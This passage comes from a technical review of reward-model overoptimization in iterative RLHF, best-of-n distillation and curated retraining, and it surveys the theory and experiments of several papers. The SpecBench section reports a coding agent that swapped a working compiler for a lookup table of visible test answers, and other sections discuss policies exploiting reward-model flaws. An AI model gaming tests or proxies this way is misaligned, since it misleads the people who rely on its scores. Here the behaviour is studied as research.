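If the reward model stays fixed, every round repeats all of its errors, while Gao and colleagues' formula assumes that retraining is a completely fresh start. Actual retraining probably falls between these two cases. The calculation below is new and uses a simple model in which the proxy reward is the gold reward plus normally distributed noise.

Suppose the proxy in round t is G + e_t, where G is the gold reward and e_t is that round's error. Across the original policy's responses, G and the errors are jointly normal. The errors are independent of G, with mean zero, variance σ² and correlation ρ between any two rounds. Each round starts from the previous round's policy and multiplies each response's probability by exp(λ × proxy score), where λ = 1/β is the strength of the reweighting.

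1. After T rounds, the policy has multiplied each response's original probability by exp(λS), up to a constant, where S is the sum of its T proxy scores: TG + e₁ + … + e_T.
2. Reweighting by exp(λS) shifts the average of any jointly normal quantity by λ times its covariance with S.
3. The latest error, e_T, has a covariance of σ² with itself, ρσ² with each of the T − 1 earlier errors, and zero with gold reward.

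On average, the latest proxy therefore overstates the quality of the policy's responses by

λσ²(1 + (T − 1)ρ)

The table gives this gap as a multiple of its size after one round:

| Rounds | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 8 | 1 | 4.5 | 8 |

If the reward models' errors are unrelated from round to round, the gap resets each round and stays the same size. If the errors are identical, the gap grows in proportion to the number of rounds, as it does in training with a fixed reward. Any positive correlation makes the gap grow, because the policy already favours the responses that the new reward model tends to overrate.

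This growth depends on the correlation staying the same however far apart two rounds are. If the correlation halves with each extra round between them, the gap never exceeds twice its first-round size. The correlation would not fall in this way for errors that come from a source common to all rounds, such as labellers who always prefer longer answers.

The formula describes the gap between proxy and gold reward and does not predict a fall in gold reward. Because the errors are independent of quality, average gold reward rises by λT times the variance of gold reward, whatever the value of ρ. If that variance is 1 and the variance of the errors is 0.25, the gap after one round is 20% of the apparent improvement. After four rounds, it is still 20% if the errors are identical in every round, but 6% if they are unrelated between rounds.

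Continuing through T rounds is equivalent to optimizing the average of the T reward models at T times the strength. As in an ensemble, unrelated errors cancel out in this average, but shared errors don't. If the errors of any two reward models have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the average's error variance stays above half that of a single model, however many rounds the developer runs.

A newly trained reward model may also be a poor check on the old ones. Before the policy has been optimized against it, the new model overrates the policy by λσ²Tρ. With ρ = 0.5, the new model overrates the policy from round four by 2 units, while the reward model used in that round overrates the same policy by 2.5. Replacing the old reward model would therefore reveal only a fifth of its overstatement.

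The errors of successive reward models are likely to be somewhat correlated, because the models often share a base model, labellers and old comparisons. *StaQ* (2025) discusses the same issue in reinforcement learning more generally. In theory, errors from successive rounds average out, but in practice they may not, because researchers often reuse the previous network and overlapping data.

Correlation also affects Gao and colleagues' assumption that distances add up across rounds. In this model, they add up exactly only if all the proxies rank responses identically, in which case retraining has changed nothing. When the proxies are good, the assumption is still nearly correct. With the variances above and unrelated errors, four rounds cover 3.7 times the distance of one, rather than four times.

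In this model, a policy reset would remove the accumulation. Only the last round's reweighting would remain, so the gap would be λσ² for any ρ. The reset would also remove the gold reward gained in earlier rounds.

### Retraining on what a curator picks

Repeated selection can also happen without a reward model. Image generators such as Midjourney offer several pictures for each request, users pick one, and the chosen pictures end up in the training data of later models. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses this loop. In this analysis, a curator sees K outputs and picks one. The probability of picking a given output is proportional to e^r, where r is the reward the curator assigns to it, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options. The next model learns the distribution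 of the chosen outputs exactly.

If K is very large, each round multiplies an output's probability by e^r, up to a constant. After t rounds, the model matches the ideal policy for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight 1/t, although the procedure neither trains a reward model nor calculates the penalty. This is the β/T identity with β = 1. For smaller K, a round can multiply an output's probability by at most K, which limits how fast the model changes.

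Ferbach and colleagues proved that each round raises the average of e^r by at least

((K − 1)/K) × (variance of e^r) / (highest possible value of e^r)

The average reward therefore keeps rising as long as rewards vary. Over repeated rounds, it converges to the maximum and the variance converges to zero. The proof assumes that rewards have an upper limit and that the first model can produce outputs with rewards arbitrarily close to it. If the first model sometimes produces outputs with the maximum reward, the process converges to a model that produces only those outputs, in their original proportions to one another.

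For example, suppose half of a model's outputs are good and half are poor, and a curator who sees one of each picks the good one 75% of the time. With K = 2, the share of good outputs rises to 62.5% after one round, then to 74%, 84% and 91% over the next three. The gains shrink as poor outputs become rare.

The guarantee concerns the curator's own reward. If the curator's choices are the gold standard, gold reward rises, but outputs become less varied. If the curator is a flawed reward model, the loop is still guaranteed to converge on whatever that model rates highest, which in Gans's example is the bad answer.

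Ferbach and colleagues illustrated this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. In each round, their model generated 50,000 images and a simulated curator kept 2,500. When the curator favoured images that a classifier labelled as aeroplanes, the model ended up producing almost nothing else. In another run, the curator favoured images that the classifier was confident about, whatever the class. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the proportions of the classes became steadily more unequal.

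When real images made up two-thirds of each round's training data, the classes instead stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose for a while before levelling off. Similarly, in the example with good and poor outputs, if two-thirds of each round's data come from the original half-and-half mixture, the share of good outputs settles at about 56% rather than approaching 100%.

For any number of rounds, Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of e^r stays above its original level. They also proved a limit on the model's KL divergence from the original, provided that curated outputs make up a share s of the training data below 1/K:

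KL ≤ log[(1 − s)/(1 − sK)]

With K = 2 and s = 1/3, the limit is log 2, or 0.69 nats. The threshold of 1/K is the same as the one for mixing the original policy back into repeated best-of-n. The reason is similar, since one selection can multiply a response's probability by up to K, and the selected share must be small enough to offset this. Above the threshold, the theorem gives no limit, but the original data still prevent complete collapse.

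These results cover one model and one curator. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) extends the analysis to several models that train on one another's curated outputs. More curation always helps in the long run when a model trains only on its own outputs, but with several models it can make alignment worse. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) added a second curator. A model's owner filters its outputs first, and then the public chooses which to share. They proved that no process of this kind can preserve diversity, give both sides equal influence and make the result independent of the starting model all at once.

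### Accepted updates that lower the true score

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that testing each new model and accepting it only if its score improves does not always prevent cumulative damage, even if the test score has no measurement error. The paper constructs a series of updates that each raise the test score while lowering the true score.

In their example there are 2k tasks. The true score counts the tasks that a program eventually solves, while the test score counts only those it solves within a time limit. The first program solves every task, but too slowly for the test, so its true score is 2k and its test score is 0. Each update makes two changes:

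1. The program now solves one of the slow tasks within the time limit, which raises the test score by 1.
2. It gives a wrong answer on another slow task, which lowers the true score by 1 and leaves the test score unchanged.

After k updates, the test score has risen from 0 to k and the true score has fallen from 2k to k. With ten tasks, the first program solves all ten, while the final program passes five in the test and fails the other five outright.

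In this construction, the harm happens where the test can't detect it, and every round uses the same test. This can happen without random measurement error or a program that tries to deceive the test. In the correlated-error model, a blind spot that persists from round to round behaves like an error with ρ = 1, but here the error is also related to quality, so the true score falls. Retraining a reward model would not help if the new labels came from judges with the same blind spot, such as labellers who never have time to check whether code runs correctly.

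The proposition shows that such a series of updates exists, not that training is likely to find one. A first program that fails the whole test is also an extreme starting point. Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the small-budget test for each round but occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger budget. In their example, a time limit long enough for the slow solutions would reveal the loss immediately. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the process that proposes updates adapts to the schedule of these larger tests.

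## Experiments that repeat selection against the same reward model

If distillation were exact, repeated selection with one reward model would move a policy along its single-round curve and eventually past the peak. In experiments, the proxy score rises over many rounds. The effect on quality is much less clear, because most researchers measured little besides the score they were optimizing. The best evidence comes from a 2023 translation experiment, in which human raters favoured models from the first round even though those from the second scored higher on the reward model.

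### BOND and its moving anchor

Sessa and colleagues' iterative version of BOND starts with a copy of the original policy as its anchor. After a set number of training steps, the current policy becomes the new anchor, and distillation continues with the same reward model and n.

The experiment tested this on a T5 language model that summarized news articles. The reward model measured whether the article supported the summary, and the anchor moved every 1,000 steps. The experiment compared iterative runs with n = 2 and n = 4 against single-shot runs that distilled best-of-4, best-of-8 and best-of-16 from the original policy.

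The single-shot runs levelled off, sooner for smaller N. The iterative runs kept gaining reward, faster with n = 4 than with n = 2. A single-shot run levels off because its target is fixed. If a policy matched best-of-N exactly, the average logarithm of its responses' quantiles would be −1/N, which is −0.25 for N = 4 and −0.06 for N = 16. Iterative runs can keep gaining because moving the anchor also moves the target. However, the two kinds of run followed essentially the same curve when plotted against KL divergence from the original policy.

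That agreement supports the mathematics of repeated selection, but it is not evidence about gold reward, because the quantiles rank summaries by the reward model's own scores. Sessa and colleagues report no independent rating of the summaries. A summary that repeated one safe fact from the article could score highly under this reward model without being useful, and the plot would look the same.

Sessa and colleagues point out that with the iterative version, developers don't have to choose N in advance. But a fixed N also limits how far the policy can move from its starting point. Without that limit, developers have to decide when to stop, and they can't base that decision on the proxy score.

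### A slower anchor, and the tests on Gemma

For Google's Gemma models, Sessa and colleagues used J-BOND, a variant that takes less compute. Each step draws one response from the policy and two from the anchor. The policy learns to imitate the better of the anchor's two responses, and it is penalized by log 16, about 2.8, if its own response scores below both. A response of median quality scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is log 2, about 0.69, the same as under exact distillation.

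The anchor also moves differently, with its parameters shifting a small fraction of the way towards the policy's after every step (2% in the main runs). On a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, this gradual update reached the same reward as replacing the anchor every 50 steps, at a much lower KL divergence. On a 2-billion-parameter model, an additional penalty for moving away from the anchor slowed the drift further and improved the trade-off between reward and KL.

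A slowly moving anchor delays drift but does not limit it. If the anchor shifts by 2% per step, the original parameters still have a weight of 36% in it after 50 steps, but less than 2% after 200. Schemes that mix the original policy back in after every round keep a permanent share of it. In the 7-billion-parameter run, KL divergence grew steadily, as the theory would suggest, since each exact round of best-of-2 eventually adds log 2, or 0.69 nats.

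J-BOND also reached a higher reward at a given KL divergence than REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, at any of four penalty weights. This does not necessarily mean its answers were better, because in Gao and colleagues' experiment a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not change the gold reward.

The Gemma comparisons all used the optimized reward and KL divergence. For outside evidence, Sessa and colleagues cite Google's report on Gemma 1.1, whose 7-billion-parameter model they had trained with J-BOND. That model beat Mistral 7B, another company's model, on safety and instruction following. The result shows that J-BOND can be part of a successful training process, but not whether quality peaked before training ended, because the comparison covers only the finished models, which differ in much more than J-BOND.

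### RAFT: many rounds, modest movement

BOND refined a simpler loop from *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023). In each round, *RAFT* took 2,048 prompts, sampled 8, 16 or 32 responses to each, and fine-tuned the current model on the highest-scoring ones. It started from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and used a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Training continued until the score stopped rising, which typically took 15 to 18 rounds with 8 samples and 10 to 12 with 16 or 32.

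In theory, ten rounds of best-of-32 are equivalent to one selection from about 10¹⁵ samples. The trained models came nowhere near that. The table compares their scores with what best-of-n achieved from the starting model, before any rounds. (A higher sampling temperature makes responses more varied.)

| Samples per prompt | Temperature | Score of best-of-n from the starting model | Score of the trained model | Distinct word pairs | Average length |
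|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 0.77 | 25.0% | 145 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 3.41 | 2.20 | 23.0% | 161 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 2.91 | 2.18 | 23.7% | 158 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 2.48 | 2.14 | 26.3% | 146 |
| 32 | 1.0 | 3.43 | 2.29 | 25.8% | 156 |

Exact distillation would reach the third column's score after a single round, but none of these models reached it even after all their rounds. The number of rounds is therefore a poor measure of optimization strength, and a loop with many rounds may have stayed on the rising part of the curve.

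Besides the reward, Dong and colleagues measured perplexity on responses that people had preferred. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, rose only slightly, from 3.8 to about 4.0. In human comparisons on 100 prompts, the model trained with 32 samples won 40 times against the one trained with 8, lost 24 times and tied 36 times. With GPT-4 as the judge, it won 48 to 37. The extra selection that raised the proxy score had apparently not become harmful. But only finished models were compared, so the results can't show whether either model had been better a few rounds earlier.

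### ReST: human raters disagree with the reward model

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, separated generation from training so that they could use each batch of samples several times. They applied their method to machine translation:

1. In a Grow step, sample many translations of each sentence from the latest policy and add them to the original human translations.
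2. In an Improve step, discard every translation that the reward model scores below a threshold, and fine-tune the policy on the rest.
3. Repeat the Improve step with higher thresholds, up to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Start again with a new Grow step.

On a German-to-English task, the original supervised model had an average reward of 70.9 out of 100. The average rose to 77.8 after one Grow step and four Improve steps, and to 83.1 after a second Grow step and three more Improve steps. On an internal English-to-Chinese dataset, the second Grow step added only 0.8 points.

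Human raters then scored translations from 0 to 6. They preferred every version of ReST to the supervised model, but their ranking of the versions differed from the reward model's. Gulcehre and colleagues concluded that one Grow step was best by human judgement, even though further steps kept raising the reward. They suspected that the reward model became less reliable as the policy moved away from the model it started from, and warned that this risk increases with each Grow step.

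This looks like overoptimization in the strict sense, with human judgement as the gold standard. But the evidence falls far short of a measured curve, because there were only two Grow steps and the versions that people rated also differed in their training methods. Quality also had not fallen below its starting level.

Automatic measures showed the problem less clearly. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with human reference translations, didn't change under ReST, although it fell by nearly 8 points under PPO. With best-of-200 sampling, a policy trained for three Improve steps earned the highest possible reward, more than the human reference translations did, so the reward couldn't distinguish excellent translations from ones that exploited the reward model's errors.

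Gulcehre and colleagues suggested collecting human labels on the latest policy's output and updating the reward model between Grow steps, but left this for future work.

### Repeated preference optimization with a fixed judge

Newer loops often train on pairs of responses instead of only the winning response. The policy writes the responses, a judge picks the better one, and a method such as DPO trains the policy on the labeled pair. The judge can stay fixed while the pairs change every round.

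Yang and colleagues designed WIND to reach the end point of repeated best-of-n with less computation. Best-of-n depends on the logarithm of a response's chance of beating a random one, which is hard to estimate from a few comparisons. If a response loses all of them, the estimated logarithm is minus infinity. WIND uses the chance itself, so a single comparison gives a noisy but unbiased estimate. Fitting the model by least squares averages out the noise, so two responses per prompt are enough. Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), a similar method, samples a larger group for every prompt to estimate the same chance.

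Yang and colleagues proved that, with exact updates and a small enough learning rate η, the KL divergence between WIND's target policy and the current one shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + βη every round. Here β is the weight of the penalty for leaving the original policy. When the penalty is weak, the target is close to that of repeated best-of-n with the original policy mixed in, so WIND reaches roughly the same policy faster. A flawed judge remains a problem because the guarantee for training on samples includes an error term of 2δ/β, where δ is the judge's largest error in its preference probabilities. More rounds or samples don't reduce this term, and weakening the penalty increases it.

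Their experiment is one of the few with outside scores for every round. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds with each of three methods, using the same prompts and the same fixed judge, PairRM. GPT-4, which played no part in the training, then rated the models' conversations on MT-Bench, a test with a ten-point scale:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
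| SPPO | 8.03 | 7.94 | 7.91 |
| A variant of J-BOND | 7.86 | 7.85 | 7.78 |
| WIND | 7.99 | 8.06 | 8.20 |

Two methods declined slightly and one improved, so using a fixed judge did not always lead to a decline within three rounds. The differences are small, and the table gives no margins of error. It also omits the starting model and PairRM's own scores, so readers can't tell whether the proxy score rose during the declines. On school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 75.4% to 74.9% under SPPO, rose from 75.8% to 77.2% under WIND, and ended where it began under the J-BOND variant.

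*TPMM-DPO* (2026) found a much larger fall. The researchers compared each round's model with GPT-4.1-nano and adjusted the win rates for answer length. Under ordinary iterative DPO, the win rate peaked at 28.7% in the second round and dropped to 23.4% in the third. The third round reached 31.6% when the reference for DPO was the average of the earlier models, and 38.8% when it was a weighted combination of them. The length adjustment makes it unlikely that longer answers alone explain these differences. The win rate may have fallen because the policy exploited its judge, but DPO itself may have become unstable, which a steadier reference would also help to prevent.

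Repeated DPO can also amplify habits that have little to do with quality. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tracked how strongly a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model expressed certain traits over repeated cycles. When each cycle continued from the last model, two traits labelled "lucky" and "bliss" grew stronger, in some runs until they reached an extreme. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, they grew only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset per cycle, and stopped growing after the second cycle.

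As the traits grew stronger under DPO, coherence fell somewhat and sentences became much shorter. The model's outputs became more varied at first. The strength of a trait is not a proxy score, so these results don't measure overoptimization. They do show that resetting the policy, instead of carrying it forward, can largely prevent a habit from growing.

### Why real rounds depart from exact repetition

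The identity for repeated best-of-n assumes unlimited samples and perfect imitation. With limited samples, whether a rare response spreads depends on luck. Suppose one response in 100,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model and is always selected when it appears. Exact best-of-8 would make such responses about eight times as common every round. A round with RAFT's settings draws 16,384 responses, so there is an 85% chance that none contains the exploit. If the exploit does appear once, it becomes one of the 2,048 training examples, about 50 times its original frequency. A model that learned those examples perfectly would produce it about eight times in the next round.

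Two runs with identical settings could therefore start to decline several rounds apart, and one might never find the exploit. This makes three good rounds weak evidence that a fourth will also be good.

Imperfect imitation can slow the process, as in RAFT, or lead it to a different policy. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) proved in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that, in a single DPO update, a response's probability rises if it wins more of its comparisons than the current policy implies, and a response outside the comparisons gets no update. The proof treats responses as separate, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. In an experiment with one pair, training also raised the probability of a response similar in meaning to the winner. With a large set of pairs, many of the winning responses became less likely. A judge's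 preferences therefore do not translate directly into the next policy, and an error can spread to responses that nobody sampled.

Loss of diversity slows later rounds because selection gains less when samples are similar. The loss isn't inevitable. In RAFT, the share of distinct word pairs fell at low sampling temperatures but rose at a temperature of 1.0. Diversity also depends on the training method. *ProofOptimizer* (2025), a project on shortening mathematical proofs, compared reinforcement learning with expert iteration, which repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own successful outputs. Reinforcement learning gave better results from a single attempt, while expert iteration gave better results from the best of 32. During reinforcement learning, single attempts caught up with what the model could already do in 32, but the best of 32 improved only slightly. Because shorter proofs were the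 project's actual goal, this comparison is about diversity and not about a flawed proxy.

Keeping old data in the training mix limits how far the policy drifts more directly. Gulcehre and colleagues kept the original human translations in every Grow step for this reason, but those translations also had to pass the reward model's threshold. As the threshold rises, the reward model's filter increasingly leaves only those it scores highly. The remaining translations still keep the policy close to human writing, but they correct the reward model's errors less well than an unfiltered set would.

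### A fixed test suite instead of a reward model

A coding agent that keeps revising a program until it passes a set of tests also repeats selection against a fixed score. Selection acts on successive versions of the program, while the agent's underlying model stays the same. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not a second set of tests that checked whether the same features worked together, as the written specification required.

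Nearly all agents came close to the maximum on the visible tests. The typical gap between visible and hidden scores did not disappear with more rounds of revision, and for two of the three agents, Codex and Claude Code, it grew late in the search. (They ran on GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken.)

The gap between visible and hidden test scores can grow even while the hidden score improves, but in one case the hidden score fell. An agent building a C compiler first wrote a genuine one of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version looked up stored answers to the visible tests in a table, and it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure chose the later version because the procedure used only the visible score.

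Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the features worked separately but failed in combination, so much of the gap may reflect the difficulty of the hidden tests rather than selection pressure. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap shrank from 35 percentage points to 9 on a database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

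## Experiments that retrain the reward model each round

Gulcehre and colleagues suggested updating the reward model between rounds but did not try it. Wolf and colleagues tried it in 2025 with a simulated judge. Retraining helped a good deal when they also restarted the policy each round, but the old policy never recovered when they kept training it.

### The loop and its three choices

Wolf and colleagues took much of their design from Coste and colleagues. The policy was a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, fine-tuned on a public set of instructions called AlpacaFarm. The proxies had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs, and the judge had 7 billion. Each round had four steps:

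1. The latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts.
2. The judge picked the better response in each pair.
3. The researchers trained a new proxy, always starting from the same base model and not from the previous proxy.
4. They optimized a policy against the proxy with 6,000 steps of PPO.

They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for every variant but one. Every 300 steps, they used both the proxy and the judge to score the policy's responses to 2,000 unseen prompts. A run took about 35 hours on one GPU, plus 18 hours for the judge's scoring.

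The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.0001, so it subtracted 0.02 points of reward from a policy that had moved 200 nats from its starting point. The policies could therefore go far past their peaks.

This loop leaves three choices open, and the experiment compared several options for each:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train the proxy on | only the latest 1,000; all of them so far; a sample of 1,000 drawn equally from all rounds |
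| Which reward to optimize | the newest proxy's score; the average of all the proxies' scores; the lowest of their scores; the score of one proxy whose parameters are the average of all the proxies' |
| Where the policy starts | the original supervised model; the last round's policy; a blend |

The blend starts a new round from (1 − η) times the parameters that the previous round started with, plus η times those it ended with. If η is 1, the new round starts from the previous round's final policy.

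### Four rounds with a policy reset

The best variant kept all the comparisons, used the newest proxy and reset the policy every round. In its first round, gold reward rose and then fell steeply, dropping below zero beyond about 200 nats. In later rounds it stayed positive even at large distances. Each round's curve was higher than the last, so the new labels did more than undo the earlier overoptimization. The gap between proxy and gold scores also narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained in the fourth.

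The figure of 200 nats can't be applied to other experiments, because Wolf and colleagues don't give the formula they used to estimate KL. If they applied Coste and colleagues' estimate to whole responses, a plotted value of 200 would correspond to a true divergence of at most 20 nats.

The first round was also a weak baseline, because its proxy was trained on only 1,000 comparisons, about half the number Gao and colleagues' proxies needed to do much better than chance. A developer who starts with 100,000 comparisons has less to gain from another 1,000.

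The same arithmetic may partly explain why the gains levelled off. When developers keep all the data and add 1,000 comparisons each round, the second round doubles the total but the fourth increases it by only a third. Under Aouad and colleagues' square-root rule for the height of the peak, the fourth round would add about 40% as much as the second. This can't be the whole explanation, because gains also shrank for most of the other variants, including ones whose training sets stayed the same size.

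### More labels or newer outputs

By the fourth round, a proxy trained on all the data has four times as many comparisons as the first proxy, and three-quarters of them involve outputs from optimized policies. Either change could explain the improvement. The variants below all reset the policy and optimized only the newest proxy:

| Variant | Comparisons | Policies that wrote the responses |
|---|---|---|
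| Round one | 1,000 | original |
| Round four, latest data only | 1,000 | round three's |
| Round four, sampled data | 1,000 | original and rounds one to three |
| Round four, all data | 4,000 | original and rounds one to three |

Training on the latest data alone gave much better results than round one, especially at large KL distances, where it prevented the collapse. The two proxies had the same number of comparisons and guided policies that started from the same model, so the improvement must come from the newer outputs. This supports the idea that overoptimization happens partly because the policy leaves the region where the reward model has data. (This was the variant with fewer seeds, four instead of eight.)

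The number of labels matters too. Using all the data gave clearly higher gold reward than sampling 1,000 comparisons from the same sources, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. Sampling did only slightly better than using the latest data alone. This ranking was already visible in round two. In a further test, including every prompt exactly once in the sample made little difference.

Wolf and colleagues did not include a control proxy trained on 4,000 comparisons that all came from the original policy, so their results can't show whether a developer with a fixed labelling budget should spend it in one round or several.

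*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment at Google DeepMind that includes that comparison. It used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy and up to 200,000 simulated labels. The labels came from a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. This model chose between responses at random, with probabilities set by its confidence, so the labels were noisy, as human labels are. One method collected every label on the original policy's outputs. Another stopped after every 25,600 labels, trained a new reward model on all the data so far, and optimized a policy again from the original model, much like Wolf's best variant.

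Asghari and colleagues write that periodic retraining performs better than collecting all the labels at the start, and that the advantage grows as the rounds get shorter. But shorter rounds also mean training more models from scratch, which takes more compute. For both methods, they kept the checkpoint with the highest win rate according to the judge. Their comparison therefore shows that periodic retraining raises the peak win rate, but it doesn't show how far quality falls when training continues past the peak.

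### Merging the reward models

Keeping all the data means each proxy takes more compute to train than the last, so Wolf and colleagues looked for a way to use information from earlier rounds with less compute. With 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging scores or parameters across rounds gave about the same gold reward as using the newest proxy alone, and less than keeping all the data. Averaging scores also requires running every proxy during policy training.

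The larger proxies changed this result. At 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both did substantially better, and by the fourth round they came close to the results from keeping all the data. The ranking of these methods therefore depends on proxy size. Even the larger proxies were tiny, so a developer with a reward model of several billion parameters can't assume that merging is useless.

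### Disagreement that averages hide

A proxy and a judge can give similar average scores and still disagree about which responses are very good or very bad. Extreme scores have a large effect on optimization, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the full score distributions, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

They first rescaled each set of scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a difference in units would not count as disagreement. They then measured the similarity of any two scores a and b with a function that is 1 when the scores are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart, such as exp(−(a − b)²/2). The squared MMD is

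(average similarity of two proxy scores) + (average similarity of two gold scores) − 2 × (average similarity of a proxy score and a gold score)

If the two distributions are identical, all three averages are equal and the total is zero.

In an invented example, the proxy gives half of a policy's responses a score of 1 and the other half −1, while the judge gives 90% of them 0.33 and the other 10% −3. Both sets of scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but only the judge's scores include a small group of very low values. The squared MMD between the two sets is about 0.28.

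In the variant that kept all the data, the mismatch at first shrank during training, as the policy's outputs became more like those in the proxy's training data. It grew again at large KL distances in every round, fastest in the first. Retraining therefore made the proxy reliable over a wider range of outputs, but the policy could still move outside that range. Average scores alone overstated how fully retraining had fixed the proxy in the later rounds.

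MMD doesn't measure whether the two scorers give high scores to the same responses. If gold scores are spread symmetrically around zero, a proxy that flips the sign of every score has an MMD of zero. The variant that used only the latest data had a consistently low MMD in the fourth round, yet its gold reward was lower than with all the data. A low MMD is therefore a poor substitute for measuring gold reward.

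### Continuing from the last policy

Wolf and colleagues tested the effect of the policy's starting point by comparing policies that used the same sampling of comparisons from all rounds. When the policy was reset each round, gold reward improved every round. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover. Their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, although each round had a new reward model trained partly on their latest outputs.

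The researchers attribute this to a loss of entropy, meaning that the policy's responses had almost no randomness left. A policy that has converged on one kind of bad response rarely samples a better one, so even an accurate reward model has little to reinforce.

The blended start did better. Its average gold reward improved steadily over the four rounds, more so with the larger proxy, but it didn't catch up with the reset. Despite the better average, seeds that had overoptimized badly did not recover under blending either. Wolf and colleagues think blending might match or beat the reset after more rounds, because each reset discards useful training, but four rounds were too few to test this.

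Other experiments show that continuing can work if the policy has not already collapsed. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter policies for 600 steps with a KL penalty 50 times as heavy as Wolf's. When the policy and a weak proxy both came from the Qwen family, about 41% of the gain in proxy score came without a matching gain in gold reward, but gold reward levelled off instead of falling.

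Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, continued training policies of this kind against better reward models. The old proxy was trained on 3,000 comparisons, and the three replacements on 20,000 or 80,000. Within 30 steps, all three replacements had narrowed the proxy–gold gap and raised gold reward compared with keeping the old proxy. The replacement trained on 80,000 comparisons narrowed the gap most, and the three still ranked in the same order after 200 steps.

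These policies had less to recover from than Wolf's. Their new reward models were also much better than the old one, though none had trained on the policies' latest outputs. The experiment replaces the reward model only once, so it doesn't test what happens when the policy exploits the new one and needs another.

Asghari and colleagues went further and updated the policy and the reward model together after every batch of 64 labels, without ever resetting either. They found that earlier algorithms of this type eventually collapsed. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse but also reduced the final quality. Their solution was a small change to the policy's update rule, which normally reinforces a response by

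(the reward model's probability that it beats the other response) − ½

The two responses in a pair then receive equal and opposite pushes. Adding a small positive constant to both prevented the collapse. Since this does not change the reward model, at least some collapses of continuing policies may come from the update rule rather than errors in the reward.

Once they also chose response pairs that the reward model was uncertain about, fewer than 20,000 labels gave the same win rate as 200,000 labels collected on the original policy. New labels can therefore be useful without a policy reset. In Wolf's experiment, the reset prevented a failure that other researchers have avoided by different means.

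### How the rounds compare with the theory

In the most optimistic case of Gao and colleagues' formula for k rounds, a policy that continues training from the previous round accumulates gains. In Wolf's experiment, such policies got stuck instead.

That is consistent with the formula's arithmetic, which also gives accumulating losses when every round overshoots as far as Wolf's first did. But the formula includes a new early rise in each round, and a policy that has lost its variety has little room for one. Wolf and colleagues did not stop each round near its peak, which would have been a fairer test of the optimistic case.

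With a policy reset, the later curves improved partly because the reward model had more data, which the formula's constant coefficients can't represent.

Wolf and colleagues also considered whether repeated retraining should eventually converge. They borrowed the idea of performative stability from work on predictions that change what they predict. A reward model is performatively stable if developers can optimize a policy against it, label that policy's outputs, retrain, and get the same reward model back. A known theorem guarantees steady convergence to such a point, but only if small changes in the reward model cause small changes in the policy's outputs and other conditions hold. The guarantee does not apply to PPO, which can turn a small change in reward into a large change in behaviour. A stable reward model could also be inaccurate, because it could still share the judge's blind spots.

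### Reweighting old comparisons instead of collecting new ones

If overoptimization comes from a mismatch between old data and new outputs, developers might reduce it without new labels. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) retrained the reward model on the original comparisons but gave more weight to those whose responses the current policy would be more likely to produce.

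A reward model can't represent human judgement perfectly, so it has to make errors somewhere, and training puts them where the data are sparse. The best reward model for the original policy's outputs is therefore generally not the best one for a later policy's outputs. Even unlimited comparisons from the original policy wouldn't solve this.

The correction multiplies each comparison's contribution to the training loss by

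w = [π(y₀ | x) · π(y₁ | x)] / [π₀(y₀ | x) · π₀(y₁ | x)]

where π is the current policy and π₀ the original. A pair that the current policy is three times as likely to produce counts three times as much, so the weighted average over old pairs equals the plain average over new ones. The labeller's preference drops out of the ratio because it depends only on the two responses, not on which policy wrote them.

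Ackermann and colleagues proved that, with enough data, the reweighted reward model approximates the best one for the current policy as closely as its architecture allows. But the error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight. If each response in a pair has become 10 nats more likely, the pair's weight is e²⁰, or about 485 million, and that single pair would dominate the training.

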